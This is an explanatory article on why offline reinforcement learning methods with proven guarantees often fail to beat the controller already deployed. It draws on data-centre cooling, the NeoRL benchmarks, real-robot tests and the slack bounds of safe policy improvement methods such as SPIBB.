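# Why offline reinforcement learning with proven guarantees often fails to beat the deployed policy, and what an absolute guarantee would require

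## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what counts as beating the deployed policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its decision rule to collect more reward over time. In the usual, online form, it learns by acting, so it makes its early mistakes in the environment it is learning about. Such mistakes are harmless in a video game but often unacceptable with patients, cars or industrial plant. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers call it batch reinforcement learning), the program has to produce a new decision rule using only a fixed set of records of past decisions and their results. The records usually come from a system already in use, so the natural test of the new rule is whether it does better than that system.

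### States, actions, rewards and return

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Conventional feedback controllers, known as PID controllers, ran the air-cooling units, each reacting to its own local sensors. The first room supplied about 20 months of logs, or roughly 180,000 records at five-minute intervals, and the second about 15 months.

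The state is the set of sensor readings at one moment: temperatures and humidity in the aisles between the server racks, air and water temperatures at each cooling unit, and the power the servers draw. A typical room has about 80 of these readings. The action is the fan speed and valve opening of every cooling unit, so a room with 11 units has 22 numbers to set. The reward is a single score for each step. Zhan and colleagues made it fall with the valve openings, with any temperature that climbs towards or past its limit, and with the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power grows with the cube of speed. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, in each state.

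The standard mathematical setting for all this is the Markov decision process. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance, and not on the earlier history. The return of a policy is then the average, over chance, of its discounted rewards:

J(policy) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Zhan and colleagues set it to 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward one day ahead counts about 5.5% as much as an immediate one. The weights on all steps sum to 100, so if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100.

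### Why learning from logs is hard

To do better than the logged behaviour, a new policy has to act differently somewhere, and the logs don't show what would have happened there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes offline learning as making and answering counterfactual queries, or "what if" questions. For example, would the cold aisle have stayed below 25°C on a hot afternoon if the fans had run at 60% instead of 80%? If the old controller always chose 80% on hot afternoons, the logs can't answer that question, and the learner has to extrapolate from other conditions. Real logs can have this little variation. During a two-day comparison in one of the server rooms, the PID controllers held several fans at an almost constant speed for long stretches.

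The learner fits its estimates on one set of situations and then relies on them in another, a mismatch called distribution shift. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the two sets look alike. One reason they differ in offline reinforcement learning is that new actions lead to new states. Slower fans make the room warmer, and the old controller may rarely have let it get that warm.

The other reason lies in the search for a high return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a problem that has a single state and a handful of actions, each with a random reward. The obvious procedure is to average the logged rewards for each action and pick the action with the highest average. An action that appears only a few times in the logs can have the highest average by luck, even when the logs contain plenty of evidence that another action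 is good. Maximising over uncertain estimates therefore tends to select overestimates. An offline learner can't correct the error before deployment by trying the action, as an online learner would.

Small errors can also compound. A single mistake can carry the policy into states unlike its training data, where its low error rate no longer applies, and it may go on making mistakes until the end of the run. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues for what should be an easy case. Every logged state comes with the optimal action, and the learner only has to imitate it, which it does with error rate ε on states like those in the logs. Over H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of wrong actions is a constant plus H²ε. If the learner can run its own policy and receive correct labels for the states it visits, the bound drops to a constant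 plus Hε. For one day of five-minute steps (H = 288) and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is about 83 and Hε is about 0.3. The figure of 83 is a worst case, and the policy would take far fewer wrong actions in a plant that drifts back to familiar temperatures after a mistake.

### Deployed, behaviour and reference policies

"The old policy" can mean any of three things. The deployed policy is the one running now, which the new one would replace. The behaviour policy produced the logs. The reference policy is whichever policy the new one is compared against in a mathematical guarantee.

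In the simplest case, a single controller collected the data by running all year with fixed settings, is still running, and is the policy the theorem uses for comparison. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) treats it as customary that the deployed method collected the data.

The behaviour policy, which describes how the logged actions were chosen, can easily differ from the deployed policy. If an engineer retunes the controllers in June, the year's logs come from a mixture of two settings, and only the later one is deployed. Zhan and colleagues propose to collect fresh data every few months and retrain, and after the first such round part of the logs would come from the learned policy itself. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a starker case from robotics, where the available data often show a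 robot doing some other task. The behaviour policy then has no meaningful performance on the task of interest, so a proof that the new policy beats it is useless.

Often nobody can write down the behaviour policy. The common substitute is behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions by supervised learning and ignores the rewards. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a clone when the user supplies no reference policy, and Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often use one as the baseline for judging offline methods. Beating the clone means beating an imitation of whatever produced the data, but an operator deciding whether to replace a controller needs a comparison with the controller now in use.

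### Three kinds of guarantee

A new policy beats the deployed one if J(new) > J(deployed) in the real environment. We can't compute either number exactly from the logs, so theorists prove weaker inequalities that hold with high probability over the random sampling of the logs.

A relative guarantee has the form

J(new) ≥ J(reference) − ε

where ε is a stated slack, possibly zero. It is a promise of "no worse", up to the slack. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, point out that an algorithm can meet it trivially by handing back the reference policy unchanged.

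A comparator guarantee has the form

J(new) ≥ J(π) − ε(π), for every policy π in the class searched

and here the slack depends on how well the data cover π. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient C(π), the largest ratio between how often π visits a state and action and how often the data do. In the version that Jiang and Xie prove, the slack is proportional to √(C(π)/n), with n the number of logged steps. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time in a condition that fills 0.1% of the logs. Its coefficient is at least 100, so its slack is at least ten times that of a policy with coefficient 1, and shrinking it to the same size takes at least a hundred times as much data. If π goes somewhere the logs never go, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality is empty for that π.

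An absolute guarantee leaves the deployed policy out altogether. It takes one of two forms:

J(new) ≥ b, for a number b fixed in advance

J(new) ≥ J(optimal) − ε

Jiang and Xie prove a guarantee similar to the second form, but with the best policy in the class in place of the optimal one. Their guarantee has the demanding condition that the data cover every policy in the class.

An invented example of a cooling plant, with returns on the scale from 0 to 100, shows how much these guarantees can differ. An old controller with a return of 50 produced the logs. The best policy that the logs cover well would have a return of 60. The engineers have since installed a better controller with a return of 70, and the optimal policy would have a return of 95. The operator's contract requires a return of at least 55. The slack is 2 for the relative guarantees, 3 for the comparator guarantee and 5 for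 closeness to the optimum.

| Inequality | Return needed | Policy A (51) | Policy B (59) | Policy C (69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, against the behaviour policy | 48 | holds | holds | holds |
| Absolute, contractual floor | 55 | fails | holds | holds |
| Comparator, against the best covered policy | 57 | fails | holds | holds |
| Relative, against the deployed policy | 68 | fails | fails | holds |
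| Beats the deployed policy | above 70 | fails | fails | fails |
| Absolute, close to the optimum | 90 | fails | fails | fails |

Policy B meets its guarantee, since it improves on the policy that produced the data and competes with every policy the data cover well, but installing it would lower the operator's return by 11 points. Policy C meets a guarantee relative to the deployed policy, but is still slightly worse than that policy because the guarantee allows some slack. The theorems hold in both cases, but they don't establish whether the new policy beats the deployed one, which is what the operator wanted to know.

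Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example. An agent starts in the middle of five cells in a row. Reaching the left end gives a reward of 0.1, and reaching the right end gives 1.0. The logs come from a policy that always goes left, while the reference policy always goes right. A learned policy that goes left satisfies the comparator guarantee because it matches the best policy the data cover, but it earns a tenth of the reference policy's reward.

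The word "absolute" can mislead in this literature. The 2022 and 2023 papers just cited both present ARMOR, a method that searches for a policy that performs well relative to a chosen reference policy in every model of the environment consistent with the data. Both papers use the title "Absolute performance" for a comparator guarantee. The theorem bounds the gap between the learned policy and any chosen comparator, and the bound depends on how well the data cover both the comparator and the reference policy. "Absolute" there means that the learned policy can compete with any covered policy, not only improve on the reference. The theorem does not set a numerical floor on performance, and it implies a near-optimal policy only if the data cover one. The abstract of *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group (Cheng, Xie and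 colleagues), is easier to follow because it states separately that the learned policy outperforms the behaviour policy and that it competes with the best policy the data cover.

### Where the claim about deployment comes from

A short closing section on future work in He's survey states that many theoretically proven offline methods are not deployed because they "failed to achieve absolute more optimal performance over the current policy", which makes replacing that policy infeasible. The survey cites the 2023 ARMOR paper but gives no count of deployments and no comparison with running systems.

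The claim that performance degradation limits the adoption of offline reinforcement learning began as a conjecture. In their introduction, Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that offline reinforcement learning has seen little adoption outside academic research, and write: "One important factor we posit is the issue of performance degradation". They explain that the systems where it would be used usually have a policy running already, and a learned policy might be worse. In the 2022 version, Xie and colleagues are just as tentative, and "posit" as one reason that a real system needs more than good worst-case performance. Neither paper includes a study of organisations that considered such a method and rejected it. The difficulty of integrating a learned policy, or of testing it before it runs, would explain low adoption equally well.

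The survey also changed the claim. The ARMOR papers discuss the risk that a new policy is worse than the deployed one, but the survey's sentence is about failure to be better. A policy that exactly matches the deployed one avoids the first problem but still has the second, so nobody has a reason to switch to it.

He's survey also claims that, because of distribution shift, none of the methods it reviews has a provable absolute guarantee that does not rely on the data. This claim is about theorems, so mathematics can settle it, unlike the question of why companies do or don't adopt a method.

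The cooling study is a clear case of an offline method beating the deployed policy. Zhan and colleagues ran their learned policy for more than 2,000 hours in the two server rooms. For each unit of energy the servers used, the air-cooling units used 14 to 21% less than under the PID controllers, and temperatures stayed within their limits. The study compared separate periods with similar server loads rather than switching randomly between controllers, so differences in conditions could account for part of the gap, although two consecutive 14-day runs also favoured the learned policy. The data centre's operator at first let the researchers control only four units in each room, and gave them the rest in stages after the early trials worked.

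## How often do offline methods fail to beat the policy already running?

The cooling study is one success at one site. To estimate how often offline methods fail, researchers run the same methods on many tasks using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of logs, each paired with a simulator in which anyone can run the learned policy and measure its return. Many early benchmarks took their logs from exploratory policies, or from the training history of an online learner, which contains a lot of random trial and error. Companies rarely let their controllers explore this much. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provided logs closer to those of a working system and compared each method with the controller that produced its logs.

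### NeoRL: the controller behind the noise

NeoRL covers seven domains. Three are standard tests with simulated robots that run, hop or walk (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). The other four are an industrial process with features of gas turbines and chemical reactors, a portfolio of 30 stocks, energy storage in a group of buildings, and discount coupons on a sales platform. Most domains have logs of three sizes from controllers of three quality levels, which makes 52 tasks.

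Qin and colleagues made the controllers themselves, except for the sales platform, where the logs come from a human operator. They trained a policy online in each simulator until it stopped improving, and called the best version the expert. Weaker versions, with about 25, 50 and 75% of the expert's return, served as the deployed controllers. About a fifth of the time, the controller took a random action near its preferred one, to imitate human error and vary the logs. The industrial process was already noisy enough, so they added no noise there. The logs hold 100, 1,000 or 10,000 runs.

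Because of the noise, the behaviour policy performs worse than the controller a company would actually be running, which *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021 preprint) calls the deterministic policy. For example, the paper's best Hopper controller has a return of 2,294 without the noise and 1,551 with it. A method that only removed the noise would beat the behaviour policy by 48% without improving on the controller already running. Behaviour cloning comes close to this because it tends to average the noise away, and on most tasks the clone roughly matched the deterministic policy.

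In the published version, six offline methods failed to beat the clone in 152 of 312 comparisons (49%) across 52 tasks. The preprint, which used 51 tasks and a slightly different set of methods, has 153 failures in 306. Qin and colleagues also ranked ten policies, including the clone, the deterministic policy and the behaviour policy, on every task and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Only conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that the logs don't support, ranked significantly above the clone or the deterministic policy. Its average rank was 2.19, against 4.88 for the deterministic policy and 5.04 for the clone.

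The preprint reports every method's return on every task, so readers can count the methods' wins against each of the three yardsticks. Two of the methods, BCQ and PLAS, generate actions similar to the logged ones and allow limited changes to them. The others, MOPO and two variants of MB-PPO, fit a model of the environment to the logs and train a policy in that model.

| Method (2021 preprint, 51 tasks) | Beats behaviour policy | Beats deterministic policy | Beats behaviour cloning |
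|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 48 (94%) | 45 (88%) | 43 (84%) |
| MB-PPO, kept close to the logged behaviour | 40 (78%) | 33 (65%) | 29 (57%) |
| PLAS | 37 (73%) | 31 (61%) | 28 (55%) |
| BCQ | 29 (57%) | 22 (43%) | 23 (45%) |
| MB-PPO, unrestricted | 15 (29%) | 15 (29%) | 15 (29%) |
| MOPO | 11 (22%) | 12 (24%) | 13 (25%) |

BCQ beats the behaviour policy on most tasks but loses to the controller behind that policy on most tasks. Reporting only the first comparison would suggest that BCQ usually improves on existing practice.

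The same scores show that offline methods win less often against better controllers. Together, the six methods beat the weakest deterministic controllers in 65% of comparisons, the middle ones in 54% and the strongest in 36%. CQL won all 34 of its comparisons with the weak and middle controllers but lost to the strongest on six of 17 tasks. Some decline is unsurprising, since a better controller leaves less room for improvement, but even the strongest controllers here achieved only about three quarters of the expert's return. A company that has spent years tuning its controller should expect a win rate nearer to 36% than to 65%.

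A count of wins also doesn't show how large the wins and losses were. Trained on 100 runs from the middling HalfCheetah controller, CQL had a return of 6,106 against the controller's 6,027, which counts as a win though the gain is only 1.3%. MOPO's return was 7,958 when trained on 1,000 runs from the same controller, a gain of 32%, but with 1,000 runs from the strongest Hopper controller it was 261 against that controller's 2,294, a loss of 89%.

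In the published version, five of the seven learning methods (the six offline methods and the clone) improved when the logs grew from 100 runs to 1,000, but only three improved again at 10,000. Qin and colleagues suggest that a cautious controller keeps producing nearly the same data, so the extra runs add little new information. In the comparator guarantee, this means n grows while the concentrability coefficient of a better policy may stay as high as before.

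Much of the reputation of offline methods comes from results on data more varied than NeoRL's, like that in D4RL, an older and widely used benchmark. Qin and colleagues compared the two benchmarks to see how exploratory logs affect results. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100, CQL beat D4RL's behaviour policy on Walker2d by 63.7 points and NeoRL's by 14.3. The margin was more favourable on D4RL in 10 of 12 such comparisons.

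### NeoRL-2: seven tasks without the noise

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, removed the noise. Its controllers are all deterministic, so the behaviour policy is the same one an operator would be running. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes learning harder because the logs contain no random departures from the policy.

The seven tasks add difficulties that the team had met in its own applied work. Water takes time to travel down a 100-metre pipeline, so adjusting the inlet gate affects the outlet only after a delay. Medication acts slowly on the blood glucose of a simulated diabetic patient, who also eats at random times. Wind disturbs a landing rocket, and a hopping robot meets different ground friction in each run. The logs for a task with two masses joined by springs and dampers came from a PID controller, as in the cooling study. The fusion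 task has only 2,000 logged steps for training, compared with the standard 100,000. In the last task, a running robot has to stay within a safety limit, and the logs contain no data from beyond it.

Gao and colleagues tested eight offline methods and a clone, scoring them on the same scale from 0 to 100. The table's last column gives the scores of a newer method, ACPO, from *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026).

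| Task | Data policy | Clone | Methods ahead of the data policy | Best of the eight | ACPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 3 of 8 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose | 73.9 | 75.1 | 1 of 8 | 74.2 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 72.8 | 2 of 8 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopper, random friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 8 of 8 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Two masses on springs | 56.6 | 65.1 | 8 of 8 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
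| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | 6 of 8 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| HalfCheetah with safety limit | 73.6 | 70.2 | 0 of 8 | 71.2 | 67.1 |

The eight methods beat the data policy in 28 of 56 comparisons, so the failure rate is again one half. They won by at least 5 points in 17 comparisons and by at least 10 points in nine, six of which were on the two-mass task. No method won by at least 5 points on more than three of the seven tasks.

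The losses were often much bigger than the gains. On blood glucose, only TD3BC beat the data policy, by 0.3 points. The other seven methods scored below 35, and four of them scored 11 or less, not far above a policy that doses at random. On the task with the safety limit, where a breach ends the run with a large negative score, RAMBO averaged −422, with a standard error of 307.

An operator has to choose a method before seeing which one wins on its own plant, so the best score in each row overstates what the operator can expect. TD3BC looks like the most reasonable choice in advance. It combines ordinary value maximisation with a penalty for straying from the logged actions. It beat the data policy on six of the seven tasks and lost by 5 points on the other, but its gains were under 1 point on two tasks and above 10 only on the pipeline, where the standard error was 7.5. The clone beat the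 data policy on three tasks.

### What newer methods score

ACPO, published in January 2026, changes this picture considerably. Like TD3BC, it limits how far the new policy may move from the logged behaviour, but it adjusts the limit during training. The limit can range from requiring close imitation of the logs to allowing any action the old controller might have taken. It typically tightens early in training, when value estimates are poor, and relaxes later.

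ACPO beat the data policy on six of the seven tasks, and by at least 9 points on five of them. Gao and colleagues' 2025 finding no longer holds that no method gained 5 points on more than half of the tasks. ACPO's average on the pipeline also reaches 95, the score they treated as solving a task.

Its one failure is on the task with the safety limit, where it scored 6.5 points below the data policy and 3 below the clone. None of the nine methods has beaten the controller on that task. The averages also come from only three training runs per task, and some of the runs differed widely, which matters because an operator installs the policy from a single run. On rocket landing, the average gain was 9.3 points and the standard deviation was 10.2, so a run one standard deviation below average would be slightly worse than the old controller.

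The evidence for these gains is experimental, and the paper's theorems don't predict them. The theorems guarantee that ACPO's return is at least the behaviour policy's return minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. Part of the penalty is multiplied by 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so this relative guarantee can be very loose. The theorems also require the log-probability of every action under the behaviour policy to be bounded. A deterministic controller choosing from a continuous range doesn't meet that condition, and NeoRL-2's logs come from deterministic controllers.

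Other recent papers still report results on the original NeoRL, often on only a small part of it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports a score of 81.1 for its method, NEUBAY, on the medium-quality HalfCheetah logs, compared with 54.6 for CQL and about 50 for the controller itself. That is a large improvement over the methods of 2022. But the paper's NeoRL table covers only the robot locomotion tasks, and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), following earlier studies, also uses only the three robots, with 1,000 runs each. Those are the domains NeoRL shares with older benchmarks. An operator can't infer much from progress on them about the industrial process, where BCQ and MOPO lost to the controller on every task in the preprint.

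### A test on real robots

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) compared offline methods with the expert policies that produced their logs, using physical three-fingered robots that push a cube to a target or lift it. The expert policies had been trained in simulation. The offline methods trailed the experts by more on the real robots than in simulation.

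Mixing in runs from a weaker policy also made the methods worse, even though the data still included the expert's runs. In principle, rewards should help here, since they show which runs to copy. Any plant that has retuned its controllers has a similar mix in its logs, and its current settings may be the best of them.

### How much weight the failure rates can bear

The failure rate of one half comes from two sets of tasks that researchers chose partly because they were hard, so it doesn't estimate how often offline methods would disappoint a company. Gao and colleagues say their simulators are meant to reproduce particular difficulties, not to copy real systems faithfully. Their fusion simulator is a neural network fitted to data from a real device. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a benchmark, also uses models learned from the operating records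 of one tokamak, DIII-D. Two of the methods compared in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) had previously been tested on that control problem only in simulation. The failure rate in real systems could be higher or lower than in these simulators. Designers can build more difficulties into a simulator than a typical plant has, but a simulator doesn't age, lose a sensor or acquire new equipment halfway through the year.

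Both benchmarks choose settings in a way that favours the offline methods. Each method has adjustable settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and the results depend heavily on them. The researchers trained policies with many combinations of settings, ran them in the simulator, and reported the combination with the best average. To do the same, an operator would have to install each candidate on the live system. Qin and colleagues therefore call these results an upper bound. When they chose policies from the logs alone, the clone's average rank was better than that of every offline method. The preprint's search covered 20 combinations for CQL and 4 for BCQ, so part of CQL's lead over BCQ may come from having more attempts. The number of attempts can't explain the whole ranking, because MOPO had 16 and did worst. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), which also uses NeoRL-2, avoids some of this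 problem by fixing its two main settings at the same values for every task.

Both NeoRL papers have several authors who work at Polixir Technologies, a company that applies reinforcement learning to industrial control, recommendation and sales. The sales task grew partly out of one of the company's projects, and the company distributes the newer data under its *Dataset Card for NeoRL‑2*. Its experience is a good reason to take the list of difficulties seriously, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that published methods aren't enough for real problems. This is less of a concern because anyone can download the logs and simulators and check. The ACPO paper doesn't independently check the older methods, because it reuses Gao and colleagues' scores for them, rounded to one decimal place.

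The theorems attached to these methods also may not apply to the programs tested. MOPO's proof, for example, assumes a penalty large enough to cover the learned model's error. The program measures uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks, and the preprint uses whichever of four penalty weights performed best. Nobody checked that the penalty covered the error. MOPO's failure on Hopper therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions may not have held. For the same reason, CQL's good record isn't evidence that a guarantee held. Neither benchmark includes ARMOR or a safe policy improvement method, so the failure rates describe offline reinforcement learning as commonly practised, which is only loosely connected to the proven results.

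Even when an offline method clearly wins, the rewards it was trained on may not be the cause. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero at every step or the true reward with its sign reversed, and the agents still did well on many standard tasks. According to the paper, pessimistic methods penalise a policy for leaving the states and actions in the logs, so an agent has an incentive to stay among them for as long as it can, whatever the rewards are. In many benchmarks, the policies that stay there longest also happen to be good ones. For example, if a run ends when the robot falls over, an agent that only tries to stay within the logged states and actions will learn to keep walking.

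Two of NeoRL's robots, Hopper and Walker2d, have runs that end early in this way. Retraining each method on false rewards would show how much of its score depends on the true ones, but neither NeoRL nor NeoRL-2 reports this control. NeoRL-2 does provide weaker evidence that some wins may not depend on the rewards. Its clone, which is trained without rewards, beat the data policy by 8.5 points on the two-mass task and by 6.5 on fusion. The eight methods beat the data policy 28 times in total, and five of those wins were smaller than the clone's margin on the same task. A win of this kind is still useful to an operator whose goal never changes. But if the operator later put more weight on energy costs and retrained on the same logs, a policy that owed its success to the shape of the data might hardly change.

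## What does a safe policy improvement guarantee promise?

Safe policy improvement, which the benchmarks above left out, is a family of offline methods built around a relative guarantee. Each method has to return a policy that satisfies

Pr[ J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the slack and δ is the failure probability. "Baseline" is this literature's word for the reference policy, which in the basic setting is also the behaviour policy and the deployed policy.

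Suppose δ is 0.05 and the baseline could run many times, producing fresh logs each time. For at least 95% of those sets of logs, the method would produce a policy that falls short of the baseline by no more than the slack. An operator has only one set and can't tell whether it is an unlucky one. The return is an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy the inequality and still have some very bad runs. The slack also applies again each time the policy is replaced, so small permitted losses can add up.

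### Comparing two policies in the same model

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) shows how to make such a comparison with an imperfect model of the environment. The method uses the logs to estimate how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. Each estimate has an error margin, which shrinks as the logs include more uses of that action in that state. The models within all these margins form the version space, the set of models that the data have not ruled out. With suitable margins, this set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ.

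Petrik and colleagues show with a two-step example that it is too strict to accept a new policy only if its worst return over the version space exceeds the baseline's best return. In the first state, the baseline gets a reward of 0 and a better policy gets 1. Both policies then reach the same second state and take the same action, whose reward is either +10 or −10; the data don't determine which. The better policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the test rejects the better policy. But those two returns can't occur together, because both policies get the same reward in the second state. The better policy's return is exactly 1 higher in either model.

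The remedy is to compare the policies within each model and choose the policy whose smallest advantage is largest:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over models M of [ J(π in M) − J(baseline in M) ]

Relative pessimism maximises the policy's worst-case advantage over the baseline, while absolute pessimism leaves out the baseline's return and maximises the worst-case return itself. Under relative pessimism, the baseline has an advantage of 0 over itself in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage can't be negative. If the true environment is in the version space, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, with no error term.

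Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee a gain. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in one model and 1 in another. Action a earns 3 in the first and 1 in the second, while action b earns 2 in both. Each action beats the baseline in one model but only ties with it in the other, whereas choosing between them by coin toss beats it by 0.5 on average in both.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed and only its worst model must be found. Their practical algorithm therefore treats the consequences of the baseline's actions as known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, and the problem reduces to absolute pessimism, which is solvable in polynomial time. However, the true environment may lie outside this smaller set of models, so the proof no longer applies. On a simulated customer website, the algorithm clearly beat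 the simpler methods when samples were few, averaged over 40 runs.

### SPIBB step by step

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found a way to keep both a proof and a fast algorithm. Their method, SPIBB, changes the baseline only where the logs contain enough evidence:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Choose a threshold m and mark every state-action pair with fewer than m visits as uncertain.
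3. Build an estimated model from the observed frequencies of next states and the average observed rewards.
4. Find the policy with the highest return in that model, on the condition that it takes each uncertain action exactly as often as the baseline does.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the last step with a state that has four actions. The logs contain too few samples of actions 1 and 4.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough visits? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
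|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | no | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | no | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but little evidence supports this, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 20%. It moves action 2's 40% to action 3, the better of the two well-tested actions. The relaxed variant may take an uncertain action less often than the baseline, but never more often, so it also stops taking action 1.

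SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which an operator may not know. It also needs a baseline that varies its actions. If the baseline always takes the same action in a state, the logs contain no examples of the alternatives, and SPIBB copies the baseline there. If the baseline is a fully deterministic controller, SPIBB returns it unchanged, no matter how much data there is.

### What the slack contains

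The theorem for SPIBB gives the slack as

ζ = [4·Vmax / (1−γ)] · √[ (2/m) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ] − [ Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(baseline) ]

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Ĵ a policy's return in the estimated model. (The paper's main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof has it inside.)

Vmax is the largest absolute value of a return. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective planning horizon, which is 20 steps at a discount factor of 0.95. It appears because an error in the model can do harm at every step. The square root is the error margin for a state-action pair with m visits. Inside it, 2^S is the number of possible sets of next states, since the proof must cover an error in the probability of any set. The logarithm turns this into a term roughly proportional to the number of states. The 4 comes from bounding the error for two policies, the new one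 and the baseline, with a factor of 2 for each. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 1 would be enough, but have not proved it.

The subtracted term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline meets the condition in step 4 and so the optimiser could always have chosen it. If the first term is 0.10 and the predicted improvement is 0.15, the slack is −0.05, and the theorem guarantees a real gain of at least 0.05. The guarantee can therefore in principle go beyond "no worse", but only when the first term is small, which takes a lot of data.

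### An example with 25 states

Take an environment with 25 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a failure probability of 0.05. Suppose returns lie between 0 and Vmax, and the operator will tolerate a loss of a tenth of that range. Leaving the predicted improvement aside, the visits needed are

m = 32 · (Vmax/ζ)² · [1/(1−γ)]² · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) = 32 · 100 · 400 · 25.6 ≈ 32.8 million

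for each state-action pair that the method is allowed to change. Covering all 100 pairs would take at least 3.3 billion logged steps. At the cooling study's rate of one record every five minutes, a single pair would need 312 years. Laroche and colleagues also quote an earlier result with 8 in place of 32, for the case where every pair reaches the threshold. It brings the figure down to 8.2 million.

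The paper's experiments used thresholds from about 5 to 100. The table shows the first term of the slack at various thresholds in this example.

| Visits required per pair | First term of the slack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 × Vmax |
| 20 | 128 × Vmax |
| 100 | 57 × Vmax |
| 328,000 | 1 × Vmax |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 × Vmax |

No policy can lose more than Vmax here, so at a threshold of 20 the theorem doesn't rule out any loss, even of the baseline's entire return. The predicted improvement doesn't change this, because it is also at most Vmax.

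SPIBB can still work well at such thresholds, because the theorem has to cover every environment of this size, including those where all the estimation errors skew the result in the same harmful direction and a small error in a probability replaces the best possible future with the worst. Errors do much less harm in ordinary environments. In a grid, an agent that slips usually lands one square from where it was heading, and its expected return from there is about the same. Errors in different states also partly cancel out.

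The most common failure, however, is overestimating a rarely logged action by chance, and a few visits are enough to prevent it. Laroche and colleagues trace the worst failures of ordinary offline learning in their tests to state-action pairs seen only once or twice. Such pairs persist even in large datasets because the baseline rarely takes some actions. A threshold of 5 or 20 visits removes most of these overestimates, whether or not it meets the theorem's requirement. Good results at a low threshold are therefore evidence that the filter works, but they don't support the bound.

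### How SPIBB performed

The main experiment uses a five-by-five grid, with the same sizes and discount factor as the example. The agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, and reaching the far corner gives a reward of 1. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the optimal policy's is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated logs of 10 to 10,000 runs, trained a policy with each method and measured its true return. They repeated this 100,000 times and report the mean return and, as a more direct test of safety, the average over the worst 1% of repetitions.

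Ordinary offline learning, which optimises in the estimated model, beat the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The relaxed variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of repetitions. The standard version did too, except that it fell slightly below the baseline with low thresholds and only 10 logged runs.

Absolute pessimism did worse than ordinary learning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the logs were densest and the model's uncertainty was lowest, instead of heading for the goal. The full method includes a safety test that compares the new policy with the baseline. With fewer than 50,000 logged runs, every policy failed the test, so the method returned the baseline.

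A rival method that penalises rarely tried actions shows the same gap between theory and practice as SPIBB's threshold. In theory, the penalty should be about 100 divided by the square root of the number of visits. In practice, the constant that worked was 0.003 instead of 100, about 33,000 times smaller. At 0.004 the agent avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect.

Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and better on average, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. With a near-optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods passed as safe in the worst 1% of repetitions. They still accept some loss there, arguing that the theorem predicts it because the guarantee is only approximate. But at the threshold of 10 used in that test, the first term of the slack is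 more than 180 times Vmax, so the theorem is compatible with a loss of any size.

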